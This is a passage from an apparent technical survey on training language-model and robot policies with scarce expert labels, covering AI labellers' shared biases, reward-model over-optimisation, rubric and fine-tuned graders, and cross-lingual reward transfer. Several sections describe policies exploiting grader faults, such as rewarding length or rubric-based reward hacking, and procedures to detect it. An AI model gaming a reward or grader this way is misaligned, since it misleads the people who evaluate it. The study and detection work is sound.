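It also assumes that one threshold suits every prompt. A response's average log-probability depends on how predictable its subject is, so standard instructions for changing a tyre may score higher than a fine poem. Text can therefore pass the threshold because it is routine, even if it isn't good.

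With the 611 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 26.7% of comparisons on Alpaca Eval, after an adjustment for length. The best competing method won 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did about as well as the best competitor with 611 pairs, at 14.8% against 14.9%, but did better with 6,113, at 20.7% against 16.7%. All these models learned by direct preference tuning. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback and a version of GPT-4 judged the results, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can learn a human standard.

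A small artificial experiment raises another doubt. The correct choice was always the shortest of ten words, and the model had to learn this from labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples. Even with only ten pairs, half of them with reversed labels, it reached 75.7% accuracy. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about the rule, so the accuracy must have come from elsewhere, such as the unpaired examples or the scoring formula.

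### Asking a weak model for criticism

Labelling requires a weak model to decide which answer is better, even when both are beyond its ability. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the weak model only to suggest what the strong model should reconsider, such as a missing condition or an untested special case. The strong model then revises its answer and can ignore bad advice, whereas a wrong label goes straight into the training data.

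They first tested this without training. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the strong model solved 71.7% alone and 75.0% after criticism from a model that solved 40.0%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the strong model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

Some of that gain probably comes from having a second try. With 16 attempts per prompt, at least one answer on IFEval was correct 77.8% of the time without criticism and 90.8% with it. When Jin and colleagues chose criticism that had made a correct answer worse, where they could find any, the figure was still 88.0%. The content of the criticism mattered more on difficult science questions, where the same kind of bad criticism eliminated the gain (83.8% without criticism, 90.4% with ordinary criticism and 83.3% with bad criticism). The comparison lacks the best baseline, which would be a strong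 model revising its answer without criticism.

For training, Jin and colleagues keep a criticism only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. They then train the strong model, without the criticism, to match the word probabilities it produces when given the criticism. This is distillation, so it uses neither a reward model nor direct preference tuning. The strong model's average on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a best value of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

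The filter depends on knowing the correct answers. A developer who has them could also use them directly as rewards, but the training results include no comparison with that option or with ordinary weak labels. Where only experts can judge, an expert would have to judge each revision the filter checks. The method makes the weak model's task easier, but it still needs trusted labels.

### Errors that AI labellers share

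The main objection to all these methods is that AI labellers tend to make the same mistakes, because they learn from similar text and some learn from the same human labels. Adding more AI labels can't cancel an error that all the labellers share, such as mistaking a confident tone for accuracy.

*Confidence weighting* can make this worse, because a stronger bias can give a wrong label more weight. In the earlier length example, a biased labeller prefers the worse, longer answer by half a point, so the wrong label gets a weight of 0.24. If that answer is even longer and gains another point, the weight rises to 0.64.

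Afzali and colleagues tested the effect of biased human labels by adding harmlessness pairs with reversed labels to the labeller's training data. As the reversed share rose from 5% to 20%, the policy's harmlessness score fell with both methods tested, from 69.3 to 65.1 with their own and from 70.1 to 62.2 with Tao and Li's. Weighting may have reduced the damage, but the two methods also use different labellers, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

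*Human correction* works if people check the labels the AI labeller is confident about, but routing methods such as *RLTHF* mostly send them the uncertain ones. A developer could instead ask experts to judge 100 random pairs on which the labeller is confident, which costs $2,000 at $20 each. Suppose the labeller chose the longer response in half of these pairs, and the experts reject 20 of its choices. If it chose the longer response in 16 of those 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce 16 or more less than 1% of the time. The developer can then correct the scores for length or buy more labels on such pairs. A second expert should review the rejected choices, since some will be the first expert's errors. This check finds only biases that someone thinks to look for, and misses any that the experts share.

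*Using several judges* helps only as far as their errors differ. If the errors of m equally good judges have correlation ρ, their average is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Tao and Li tried small labellers from three model families, one at a time, and got similar policy scores, from 4.55 to 4.87. These scores don't show whether the labellers made the same mistakes, and all three had learned from the same annotators, so any bias in those labels could have reached all of them.

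A developer can measure the overlap on existing test pairs before paying for more judges. If two judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 pairs, independent errors would coincide on about four. If they coincide on 15, the correlation is

(0.15 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 1.5. Mistakes in the expert labels inflate this estimate, because they make both judges look wrong on the same pair, so it's worth having a second expert check the pairs where both judges fail. If the overlap remains high, adding a judge trained on different human labels should help more than adding another model trained on the same ones.

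## Running reinforcement learning on a reward model trained from few labels

Reinforcement learning makes a reward model's errors more harmful, because it moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. A fault that earns a high score becomes more common with each update, even if it hardly appeared in the responses the experts labelled. At some point the policy gains more reward from these faults than from better responses, and over-optimisation begins.

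### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label up to 90,000 training pairs. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then trained policies against those reward models. They used the gold model's scores to measure how the policies' true quality changed as they moved away from the starting model.

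The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this curve fits the reinforcement learning runs:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). Since KL is the square of d, the KL at the second point is e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the score peaks at a KL of 20 and is back where it started at 148. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their policies' scores peaked at a higher value and a larger KL. A larger policy gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

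Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training pairs. For example, if longer answers were always better in those pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If quality and error were independent and normally distributed with equal variances, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality on average, so quality would keep rising.

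They also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and training against them barely raised the gold score. Training on the same pairs four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many pairs helped a lot.

A threshold of 2,000 would rule out the 300 expert pairs in the earlier example budget. But Gao and colleagues' reward models had learned only from ordinary text before they saw the comparisons. A first stage on weak signals already helped Askell and colleagues' models at 500 pairs, so it may lower the threshold, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this. Their labels also contained no random error, because the gold model always marked the response it scored higher. Human comparisons are noisier and would probably raise the threshold.

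The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty is still useful to a developer who can rarely afford an expert check, because the policy changes less between checks.

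### Several rounds of labels

The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts the benefit if α and β stay the same in every round. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds adds

β × d × ln k

to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69 × βd, the third 0.41 × βd and the fourth 0.29 × βd, so each round is worth less than the one before.

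*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found a similar pattern over four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied labels on 1,000 prompts per round. For most methods, gains shrank after the third round. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far and restarting the policy from its original starting point. Policies that continued from the previous round failed to recover once they had over-optimised. These models are very small by current standards, but keeping the old labels requires only extra computing time.

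Asghari and colleagues went to the other extreme and updated both models after every 64 choices. Runs of this kind tend to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by changing the signal for each response from p − ½ to

p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats another one, and ε is a small positive number. Training then raises the probability of the sampled responses slightly more than it lowers it. Saving earlier versions of the policy or reducing the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices, so their tenfold saving in labels has yet to face human inconsistency.

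### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton ran the cycle on two tasks where quality is a matter of expert judgement. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on 500 suggested topics. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read one of about 300 proposals for alignment research and planned the best first experiment, in enough detail for someone else to carry it out.

A stronger model served as the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. It wrote a critique of each response, then scored the response from 0 to 100. Its scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across attempts. The reward model, which Ye and Benton call the proxy, started as a copy of the policy's model. In most of their methods it also wrote a critique before scoring, so "grader" is a more natural name.

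Direct training on the expert's scores set the top of the scale. In the simplest baseline, the grader received only the expert's instructions. Training against this grader, with expert checks every 50 to 100 steps to decide when to stop, recovered the 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on plans mentioned earlier. Rewriting the task prompt in response to expert feedback, without training the policy, recovered none of the gap on stories and 25% on plans.

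### Improving the grader through its prompt

The cheapest way to pass on an expert's judgement is to put it in the grader's instructions. Ye and Benton's main method did this with rubrics, which are written guides to scoring:

1. The expert grades new responses from the current policy.
2. The model that plays the expert compares its own critiques with the grader's on ten responses and writes a rubric to correct the differences. It writes 20 candidate rubrics for stories and 10 for plans.
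3. The three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's on a validation set become the new reward. The grader scores each response several times and averages the results.
4. The policy trains for 50 steps.
5. The expert grades 100 more responses. If the average score hasn't clearly fallen, the policy trains for another 50 steps. Otherwise the cycle returns to step 1.

On stories, four rounds recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert grades, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Most of the gain came in the first round. Later rubrics agreed less well with the expert, and the policy soon scored near the maximum they allowed. On plans, three rounds also recovered about 35%, with about 30 times fewer grades, but the unimproved grader did just as well.

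Each rubric was based on only ten graded responses. Choosing between the story rubrics required a validation set of 800 grades, and each check required another 100, so nearly all the labels were used for measurement. A developer with 300 labels could write rubrics this way but couldn't reliably tell which was best.

Giving the grader complete examples of expert grading worked less well, because the policy over-optimised sooner. Examples chosen separately for each prompt recovered about 35% of the gap on stories, with around 5,000 grades, but did not improve results on plans.

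### Fine-tuning the grader

Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it on a large first batch, then added new grades of the policy's latest responses at fixed intervals.

| Task and setting | Grades in the first batch | Grades in each update | Steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | All |
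| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | All |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | All |

For stories, this closes the whole gap with a third as many grades as direct training, or about 80% of it with as few as a twentieth. The story runs with the fewest grades fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which better settings might prevent. For plans, this closes the whole gap with a tenth as many grades as direct training.

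The large first batch is necessary because fine-tuning on a few samples made Qwen's grader agree less with the expert than it had before fine-tuning. Agreement recovered and then improved with more samples and more passes through them. In these experiments, the method therefore starts with about 3,000 grades, ten times the number of expert training pairs in the example budget. Pretraining the grader on weak signals might reduce this number, but Ye and Benton didn't try this.

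Grades collected after the first batch helped, even though that batch was large. Ye and Benton used the grader from each round to train a fresh copy of the starting policy. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting policy's stories. Only those from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, because they had also been trained on stories by a partly trained policy. This result, like those of Wolf and colleagues, supports restarting the policy once the grader has improved.

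The same expert model supplied the labels and measured the outcome, so any bias it has counts as quality in these results. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data could start to over-optimise at quite different times.

### How many labels the whole run takes

The ultra-light setting for stories shows how the numbers add up. If 3,000 grades are about 50 times fewer than direct training, direct training took about 150,000. Each step uses eight responses to each of eight prompts, or 64 grades, so that is about 2,300 steps. The ultra-light setting starts with 3,000 grades and adds 1,500 every 500 steps. With three updates, the total is

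3,000 + 3 × 1,500 = 7,500

which is a twentieth of 150,000 and matches the reported saving. These grades cover 2,000 steps, in which the policy writes 128,000 stories, or about 17 for each one the expert reads.

This total doesn't include checks, because the fine-tuning runs updated the grader on a fixed schedule. Checking as often as in the rubric experiments, with 100 grades every 50 steps, would add 4,000 grades, raising the total to 11,500 and reducing the saving from 20 times to 13. At half an hour per grade, a human expert would need more than three years of full-time work to give all 11,500. Checking every 200 steps would add 1,000 grades and keep the saving at almost 18 times, but the developer might notice a fall 150 steps later. Adding the check grades to the grader's next training batch would offset part of the extra grading.

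### Written feedback and scalar scores

Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as many grades as in the heavy setting. After each update, the grader agreed well with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. The policy took much longer to over-optimise against the graders trained on full critiques.

A score of 62 could reflect a weak ending or clichéd dialogue, and the score alone doesn't show which. A grader trained only on scores has to find features that predict them, and many features will work on the current policy's stories. If good stories happen to use short sentences, the grader may learn to reward short sentences, which the policy can easily produce. A critique specifies the faults, so fewer such shortcuts are consistent with it.

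In another version, the grader read the expert's critique but not the score, and graded the story in its own words. Ye and Benton removed any output that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the grader on the rest. It recovered about 80% of the gap on stories, the same as with the expert's full reasoning and scores. Experts could therefore skip the scores and spend their time on critiques.

The critique may not account for all of the improvement, however. The scalar model produced its score directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, which could make a grader harder to fool regardless of its training data. A fairer comparison would use a grader trained on its own written assessments, keeping only those whose scores matched the expert's, without seeing any critiques.

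Earlier work had also found written feedback efficient. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* fine-tuned a 40-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 human examples to produce such feedback. Abadal Lloret (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, trained policies on textual feedback using only language-modelling techniques and matched PPO on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

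### Choosing which responses to grade

Ye and Benton tested whether two rules for choosing responses would get more from each critique than random choice. One rule picked the responses on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and the other picked those on which the grader's advantages differed most from the expert's. Neither rule made the grader agree better with the expert than random choice did, at the start or after 350 steps of training. Results differed more between two prompts written from the same responses than they did, on average, between the selection rules.

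These tests covered only prompts, which hold five or ten examples chosen from a pool of about 100. Variation between prompts could easily hide any benefit from better examples. The second rule also requires experts to grade the whole pool before any examples are chosen, so it saves no grading.

Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, found that selecting which pairs to judge helped. Their policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. One hundred small networks on top of the reward model each predicted which response in a pair would be preferred, and the simulated human judged the pair on which these predictions varied most. In one case, this rule picked "positive" against "neutral" as the sentiment of a comment. The pair with the least variation was "Positive" against "Positive sentiment", and a choice between those two gives no information.

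The rule may work better here because it chooses thousands of pairs for fine-tuning. But the simulated choices all come from one consistent set of scores, and in the simulated control tasks described earlier, uncertainty rules did worse with crowdworkers than with programs. With human experts, it's probably enough to avoid pairs of near-identical responses and choose at random from the rest.

### Advantage correlation as a warning

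Ye and Benton also looked for a way to judge a grader without running reinforcement learning. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y to a given prompt, and R(y) the expert's score for it. The average expert score is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all responses. A small training step changes it by the sum of Δπ(y) × R(y), where Δπ(y) is the change in each response's probability. Suppose the step changes each probability in proportion to the advantage A(y) that the grader gives the response:

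Δπ(y) ≈ η × π(y) × A(y)

where η is the step size. Then

change in expert score ≈ η × average of [A(y) × R(y)]

The grader's advantages for a prompt average zero, so subtracting the expert's mean score from R(y) doesn't change the expected improvement. The improvement therefore depends on the average product of the grader's advantages and the expert's. Dividing that average by both standard deviations gives a correlation, which Ye and Benton average over prompts.

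Suppose the expert scores four stories on one topic 62, 58, 50 and 46, and the grader scores them 80, 70, 74 and 64. The expert's advantages are 8, 4, −4 and −8, the grader's are 8, −2, 2 and −8, and the correlation between them is 0.76. If something in the last story wrongly raises its grader score from 64 to 84, the correlation falls to −0.35. Training on these scores would then be most likely to reinforce the worst story.

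Correlating a grader's raw scores with an expert's across all prompts can be misleading. If a grader gives stories about the sea higher scores just for their topic, its scores may correlate with those of an expert who happened to score those stories higher. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, so this correlation doesn't help the policy.

The measure was useful for comparing graders of the same kind, since rubrics with a higher correlation usually led to better policies. It also fell faster during training when a grader was easy to exploit. But it has several limits:

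- It needs about 1,000 expert grades for a clean estimate. Candidate prompts typically differed by around 0.1, which is about the size of the sampling error with 100 grades.
- Noise in the expert's scores lowers it. If the true quality of stories on one topic has a standard deviation of 5 points and the expert's noise one of 4.5, even a perfect grader would reach only about 0.74.
- It describes the responses the policy writes now. A fault that the policy hasn't discovered yet has no effect on it.
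- The calculation assumes small, smooth changes. Ye and Benton found that a related estimate from the policy's gradients mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. Sudden failures, such as incoherent or very long stories, cost far more than it predicted.

A falling or negative correlation is therefore a good reason to stop and check, but a check is still needed when the correlation is positive.

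### Verified answers for some of the prompts

In mathematics, a program can check a response against a supplied correct answer, so the scarce labels are the correct answers. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a common framework for training when only some prompts have them. A labelled prompt gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For an unlabelled prompt, the policy's most common answer can replace the correct one, or the policy's confidence can serve as the reward. The framework then multiplies the GRPO advantage by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects the substitute's estimated reliability.

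The framework includes two methods that use the labelled prompts to decide which majority answers to trust. TraPO tracks each prompt's success rate during training and keeps the unlabelled prompts whose rates change in a similar way to those of labelled prompts. GeoMin compares the model's internal representations of responses with those of responses known to be correct or incorrect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics problems with these and other methods.

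| Method | Answers supplied | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer only | None | 42.7% | 67.0% |
| TraPO | 10% | 43.8% | 67.2% |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training | All | 46.7% | 69.0% |

GeoMin's lead over full supervision is small, and Yang and colleagues report no variation between runs, so it's safer to conclude that the two did about equally well. None of the seven methods they compare trains on the labelled tenth alone, which would show how much the other 90% contributed.

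A test on setting credit limits for loans does include that baseline. The score from training on 500 labelled cases alone is set to 100. Adding 1,000 unlabelled cases raised it to 111 with TraPO and 114 with GeoMin, which both filter the generated labels. Treating every majority answer as correct lowered it to 97, as did rewarding confidence. The company's real scores are private, so the size of these gains is hard to judge.

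The framework can also correct wrong answers in the labelled data. It replaces an answer when a different one has stayed the policy's most common response and its share of responses keeps growing. This helped at every error rate tested, from 10% to 90%, but only slightly when 90% of the answers were wrong and the wrong answers were ones the policy itself often gave.

All these methods are harder to apply to essays or advice, which have no single answer to count. In the nearest test, Yang and colleagues used rubrics to reward empathy in a medical assistant. They removed the 28% of examples on which the policy's reward hadn't risen between the first two passes through the data, on the theory that the rubrics for those examples were unreliable. Training on all the examples improved quality by 4.6% over the untrained model, while training on the filtered set improved it by 2.7%. Some of the removed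 examples may just have been difficult, and difficult examples are often the ones worth training on.

### When to check, when to stop and when to buy more labels

A developer with a few hundred labels can use an AI judge for frequent checks and keep the experts for decisions, because having experts grade 100 responses every 50 steps would be too expensive. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) evaluates the policy every 20 steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one from a different model family. It tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied, and the training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three strong models from different families and counts a criterion as satisfied only if all three mark it that way.

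*Rubric Dropout* argues that a judge's fixed bias shifts its curve by a constant, so the bias can't make one judge's curve rise while the other's falls. This holds only if the bias adds the same amount to every response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise, and a bias that depends on the response. A judge that overrates long answers then adds more points as the policy's answers get longer. If both judges overrate long answers, both curves can rise while quality falls, so the developer also needs some expert checks even when there is no warning.

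A workable procedure is:

1. Set aside 200 prompts for checks and keep a copy of the starting policy.
2. Every 20 to 50 steps, save the policy and have it answer these prompts. Score the answers with the reward model and with a stronger judge that plays no part in training. Record their average length and the KL from the starting policy.
3. Treat it as a warning if the judge's score falls twice in a row while the reward model's score rises, or if length or KL jumps.
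4. After a warning, or at a point fixed in advance if none comes, pause training. Have an expert compare the latest policy with the best earlier version on 50 prompts, without knowing which response came from which.
5. Continue if the latest policy wins at least 25 of the 50 comparisons. Otherwise go back to the earlier version.
6. Before buying more labels, see which response the reward model preferred in each of these 50 pairs.
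7. If it often disagreed with the expert, train it on all the old and new labels together, then restart the policy from its original starting point.
8. Stop when the best policy of a new round no longer beats the best of the previous round.

Fifty comparisons are enough for this decision, though not for a precise measurement. If the latest policy's true win rate is only 40%, the rule wrongly continues in about one case in ten. If its true win rate is 60%, the rule wrongly goes back in about one case in 17. When the two policies are equally good, the rule goes back 44% of the time, which uses some extra computing but doesn't reduce quality. Ye and Benton used a more lenient rule, continuing unless the score had dropped by at least a standard deviation. The stricter rule is safer because they too found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

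The sixth step prevents spending on unnecessary labels. If the expert prefers the earlier responses but the reward model scores the later ones higher, the reward model has a fault that labels on these responses can help correct. If the reward model also scores the earlier responses higher, unstable training is the more likely cause of the decline, and lowering the learning rate is a cheaper remedy than buying more labels.

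The developer can train the reward model on the expert's comparisons after using them to check it, because they are preference pairs on the policy's newest responses. In the $10,000 budget, the developer could set aside the money for the last 100 training labels, which would pay for two expert checks. If the first check shows that the reward model still ranks new responses correctly, the second can wait until the policy has moved further from its starting point.

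## Use in robotics and in languages with little data

Labels for robots are scarce because a person has to watch each movement, and a robot can attempt only a limited number a day. In a language such as Bodo, from north-east India, a label may take only a minute, but few speakers work as annotators. Developers therefore use judgements from more plentiful sources, such as simulators, large models or English-language data.

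### Exploring before anyone judges

An untrained robot moves almost at random, so a person comparing two clips of it has little to go on. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had the policy explore first, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

exploration reward = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour among past states)

The method then trained a reward model on choices between one-second clips. Whenever the reward model changed, the method rescored all the policy's past experience so the policy could keep learning from it.

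With 1,400 comparisons made by a program, three simulated robots learned to walk or run as well as they did with the true reward. Rescoring greatly improved results on a four-legged robot, and exploration improved them further. The researchers also taught a simulated hopper to do a backflip using 50 comparisons they made themselves.

Exploration makes the clips easier to compare, but all the information about which behaviour is good comes from the labels. PEBBLE needed up to 50,000 labels on some simulated manipulation tasks.

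### Pretraining a robot's reward model on other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained the reward model instead. They used ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 25 variations of each. They used the simulator's true reward to label 6,000 pairs of clips for each variation, or 1.5 million in all. The reward model scores each time step, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the totals for the two clips.

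No single reward model can fit all these pairs, because the same movement can be right for one goal and wrong for another, and the model doesn't see the goal. Hejna and Sadigh therefore used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly. It chooses the weights w that minimise

sum over tasks of [task's loss at (w − α × gradient of task's loss at w)]

where α is the size of a training step. Since the loss counts only after this step, w can be a poor reward model for every task as long as a little training makes it a good one.

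On a new task, the method works as follows:

1. The policy practises, and every 5,000 steps the method collects labels on 8 to 20 new pairs of clips.
2. The reward model returns to its pretrained weights and trains on all the comparisons so far.
3. The policy trains on the new scores until the next batch of labels.

Hejna and Sadigh tested this on six new tasks, with a program supplying the labels. PEBBLE, which trains its reward model from scratch, needed about 20 times as many comparisons to do as well.

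| New task | Comparisons with pretraining | Comparisons from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a window or a door | 200 | 4,000 |
| Unlocking a door or pressing a button | 500 | 10,000 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 |

With the smaller budgets, PEBBLE learned almost nothing useful. Hejna and Sadigh ran it without its exploration stage, which they had found made little difference on these tasks. A version that started from the pretrained weights but did not return to them for each new batch performed in between.

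They then replaced the program with a person who knew the tasks well. The policy learned to close a window from 64 comparisons, while PEBBLE failed completely. The policy needed 100 comparisons to learn to close a door. PEBBLE made some progress on this task, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough. The pretrained reward model encouraged the policy to grasp the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this task as a case where pretraining constrains the reward model too much.

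Human labels also required changes to the method. It normally picks the pairs of clips on which three copies of the reward model disagree most, but the two clips often looked identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh drew half the pairs at random for the window and door tasks, and they let people skip hard pairs in all the human tests. In a simpler task with four users, results began to decline when a user's choices matched the true reward less than 75% of the time.

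The method's test on a real robot arm is less convincing. The researchers trained policies in simulation with 200 or 2,000 machine-made comparisons, then transferred them to the arm. With this method, the arm stopped an average of about 6 cm from its target when reaching, compared with 11 to 13 cm with PEBBLE. When pushing a block, it missed by an average of 6 or 19 cm depending on the target, compared with 17 or 28 cm with PEBBLE. Pretraining reduced the average error in every case, but the errors still exceeded the paper's limits for success, 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

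### Feedback from vision-language models

Simulated tasks are less useful when no simulator exists for the job. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can judge recordings of real robots.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) combines such judgements with a few trusted ones. A small model converts each camera image and the written task into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists serves as a rough score. The method sorts the resulting labels much as *RLTHF* does, obtains trusted labels for some of the doubtful pairs, and uses those trusted labels to improve the small model as well. On simulated Meta-World tasks, it matched PEBBLE with 50–80% fewer trusted labels, and reusing the improved model on related tasks increased the total reduction to 75–90%.

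The rough labels can be very bad. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), small models chose the second image in at least 80% of their labels on four tasks. The paper limits the damage by adding the learned score to a true reward for success in a particular form:

extra reward = γ × score of next state − score of current state

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole attempt, the discounted terms cancel except at the beginning and end, so a robot can't collect reward by repeatedly returning to a state that the model overrates. Even when the labels were close to random, the policies did no worse than with the success reward alone. But the method requires the true success reward, which is often unavailable.

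In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to supply the whole reward. Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers had to create failures. They cut some successful videos short and changed the instructions for others, so that putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. With some real failures that people had scored, this gave 45,072 examples for teaching the model to grade attempts from 1 to 5.

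They then used the 8-billion-parameter version for reinforcement learning on a real robot arm. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts at two tasks that weren't in the training data.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Training lasted 6,000 steps, and each attempt took at most 70 steps, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per task. RoboReward needed no new human labels and recovered 64% of the gap on the first task and 88% on the second. Its lead over Gemini is fairly clear, but 20 attempts are too few to show how far it falls short of human judgment.

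*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports a worse result for RoboReward on a different arm and three other tasks. RoboReward had trouble distinguishing near-successes from successes, and the policy didn't improve reliably. The paper's own method adapts a video generator to three expert recordings of each task. Its policies improved steadily, although people still intervened during training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learned to put a lid on a pot. A vision-language model with an optimised prompt worked about as well as a hand-written success test, while the same kind of model without the optimised prompt often classified failures as successes.

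*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 100 human comparisons to train a reward model for a humanoid robot. GPT-5.5 wrote 12 possible sets of step-by-step scores for each recorded attempt. The researchers chose one set per attempt so that the total scores agreed with as many of the human comparisons as possible, then trained the reward model on the chosen sets. They trained the policy by supervised fine-tuning, marking each short stretch of movement to show whether it had gone better than most others from similar positions.

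After two rounds of 100 attempts per task, success rose from 93% to 100% at packing a box, from 70% to 98% at inserting a bottle and from 53% to 96% at passing a plate between the hands. *CLIFT* doesn't report a version without the human comparisons, so their contribution is unknown. It may be small, because each pair of attempts has 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of scores, and only one of them has to put the preferred attempt ahead. The choice of policy clearly mattered, since a weaker policy with the same reward model and demonstrations improved only from 5% to 30% at passing the plate.

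### Using a reward model in another language

A reward model built on a multilingual language model can score text in languages for which it has seen no preferences. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this on summaries in six languages and chatbot responses in three. They trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used these models to improve policies in another, with best-of-N sampling for both tasks and also reinforcement learning for summaries. The policies had already learned from example responses in the target language.

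For some language pairs, native or advanced speakers compared the improved responses with the starting policy's on 100 or 250 prompts per pair. In the best cases, they preferred the improved responses more than 70% of the time, although the reward model had been trained without preference labels in their language. Translating the preference data and training a new reward model on it worked slightly worse than direct transfer. Its responses won 57.5% of an AI judge's comparisons with the starting policy, against 58.8% for direct transfer.

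A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models learn to give higher scores to particular words, which a policy writing in a different language rarely uses and so can't exploit. Their direct evidence is weak, because word counts explained only slightly more of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language (65%) than in other languages (63%).

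All six languages have a fair amount of training text. In languages with much less text, the reward model may fail to capture the meaning of what it scores. *Relic* (2025) gives an example in which a safety reward model ranked safe responses to a harmful request above unsafe ones in English and Hindi, but reversed the order in Bodo. The responses were translations with the same content, so a cultural difference can't explain the reversal.

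### When speakers want a different answer

Differences in cultural preferences can cause transfer to fail even if the reward model interprets every word correctly. For example, when someone wants help writing to an older relative for a loan, a reward model trained on English preferences may score a direct request highly, though local readers would consider it rude. Better translation wouldn't fix this. Wu and colleagues expect transfer to be weaker on such tasks, but they didn't measure it.

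Tests on translated preferences can't measure whether a model matches the preferences of local speakers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) transferred preferences from English Reddit votes to machine translations in Korean, Thai and Chinese, and beat its baselines in all three. But the correct answer for a Thai pair was the comment that Reddit users had preferred in English. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) trains on 3,000 pairs per language, including Swahili and Bengali. A GPT-5 model translated these pairs from UltraFeedback, so none records a local speaker's judgement.

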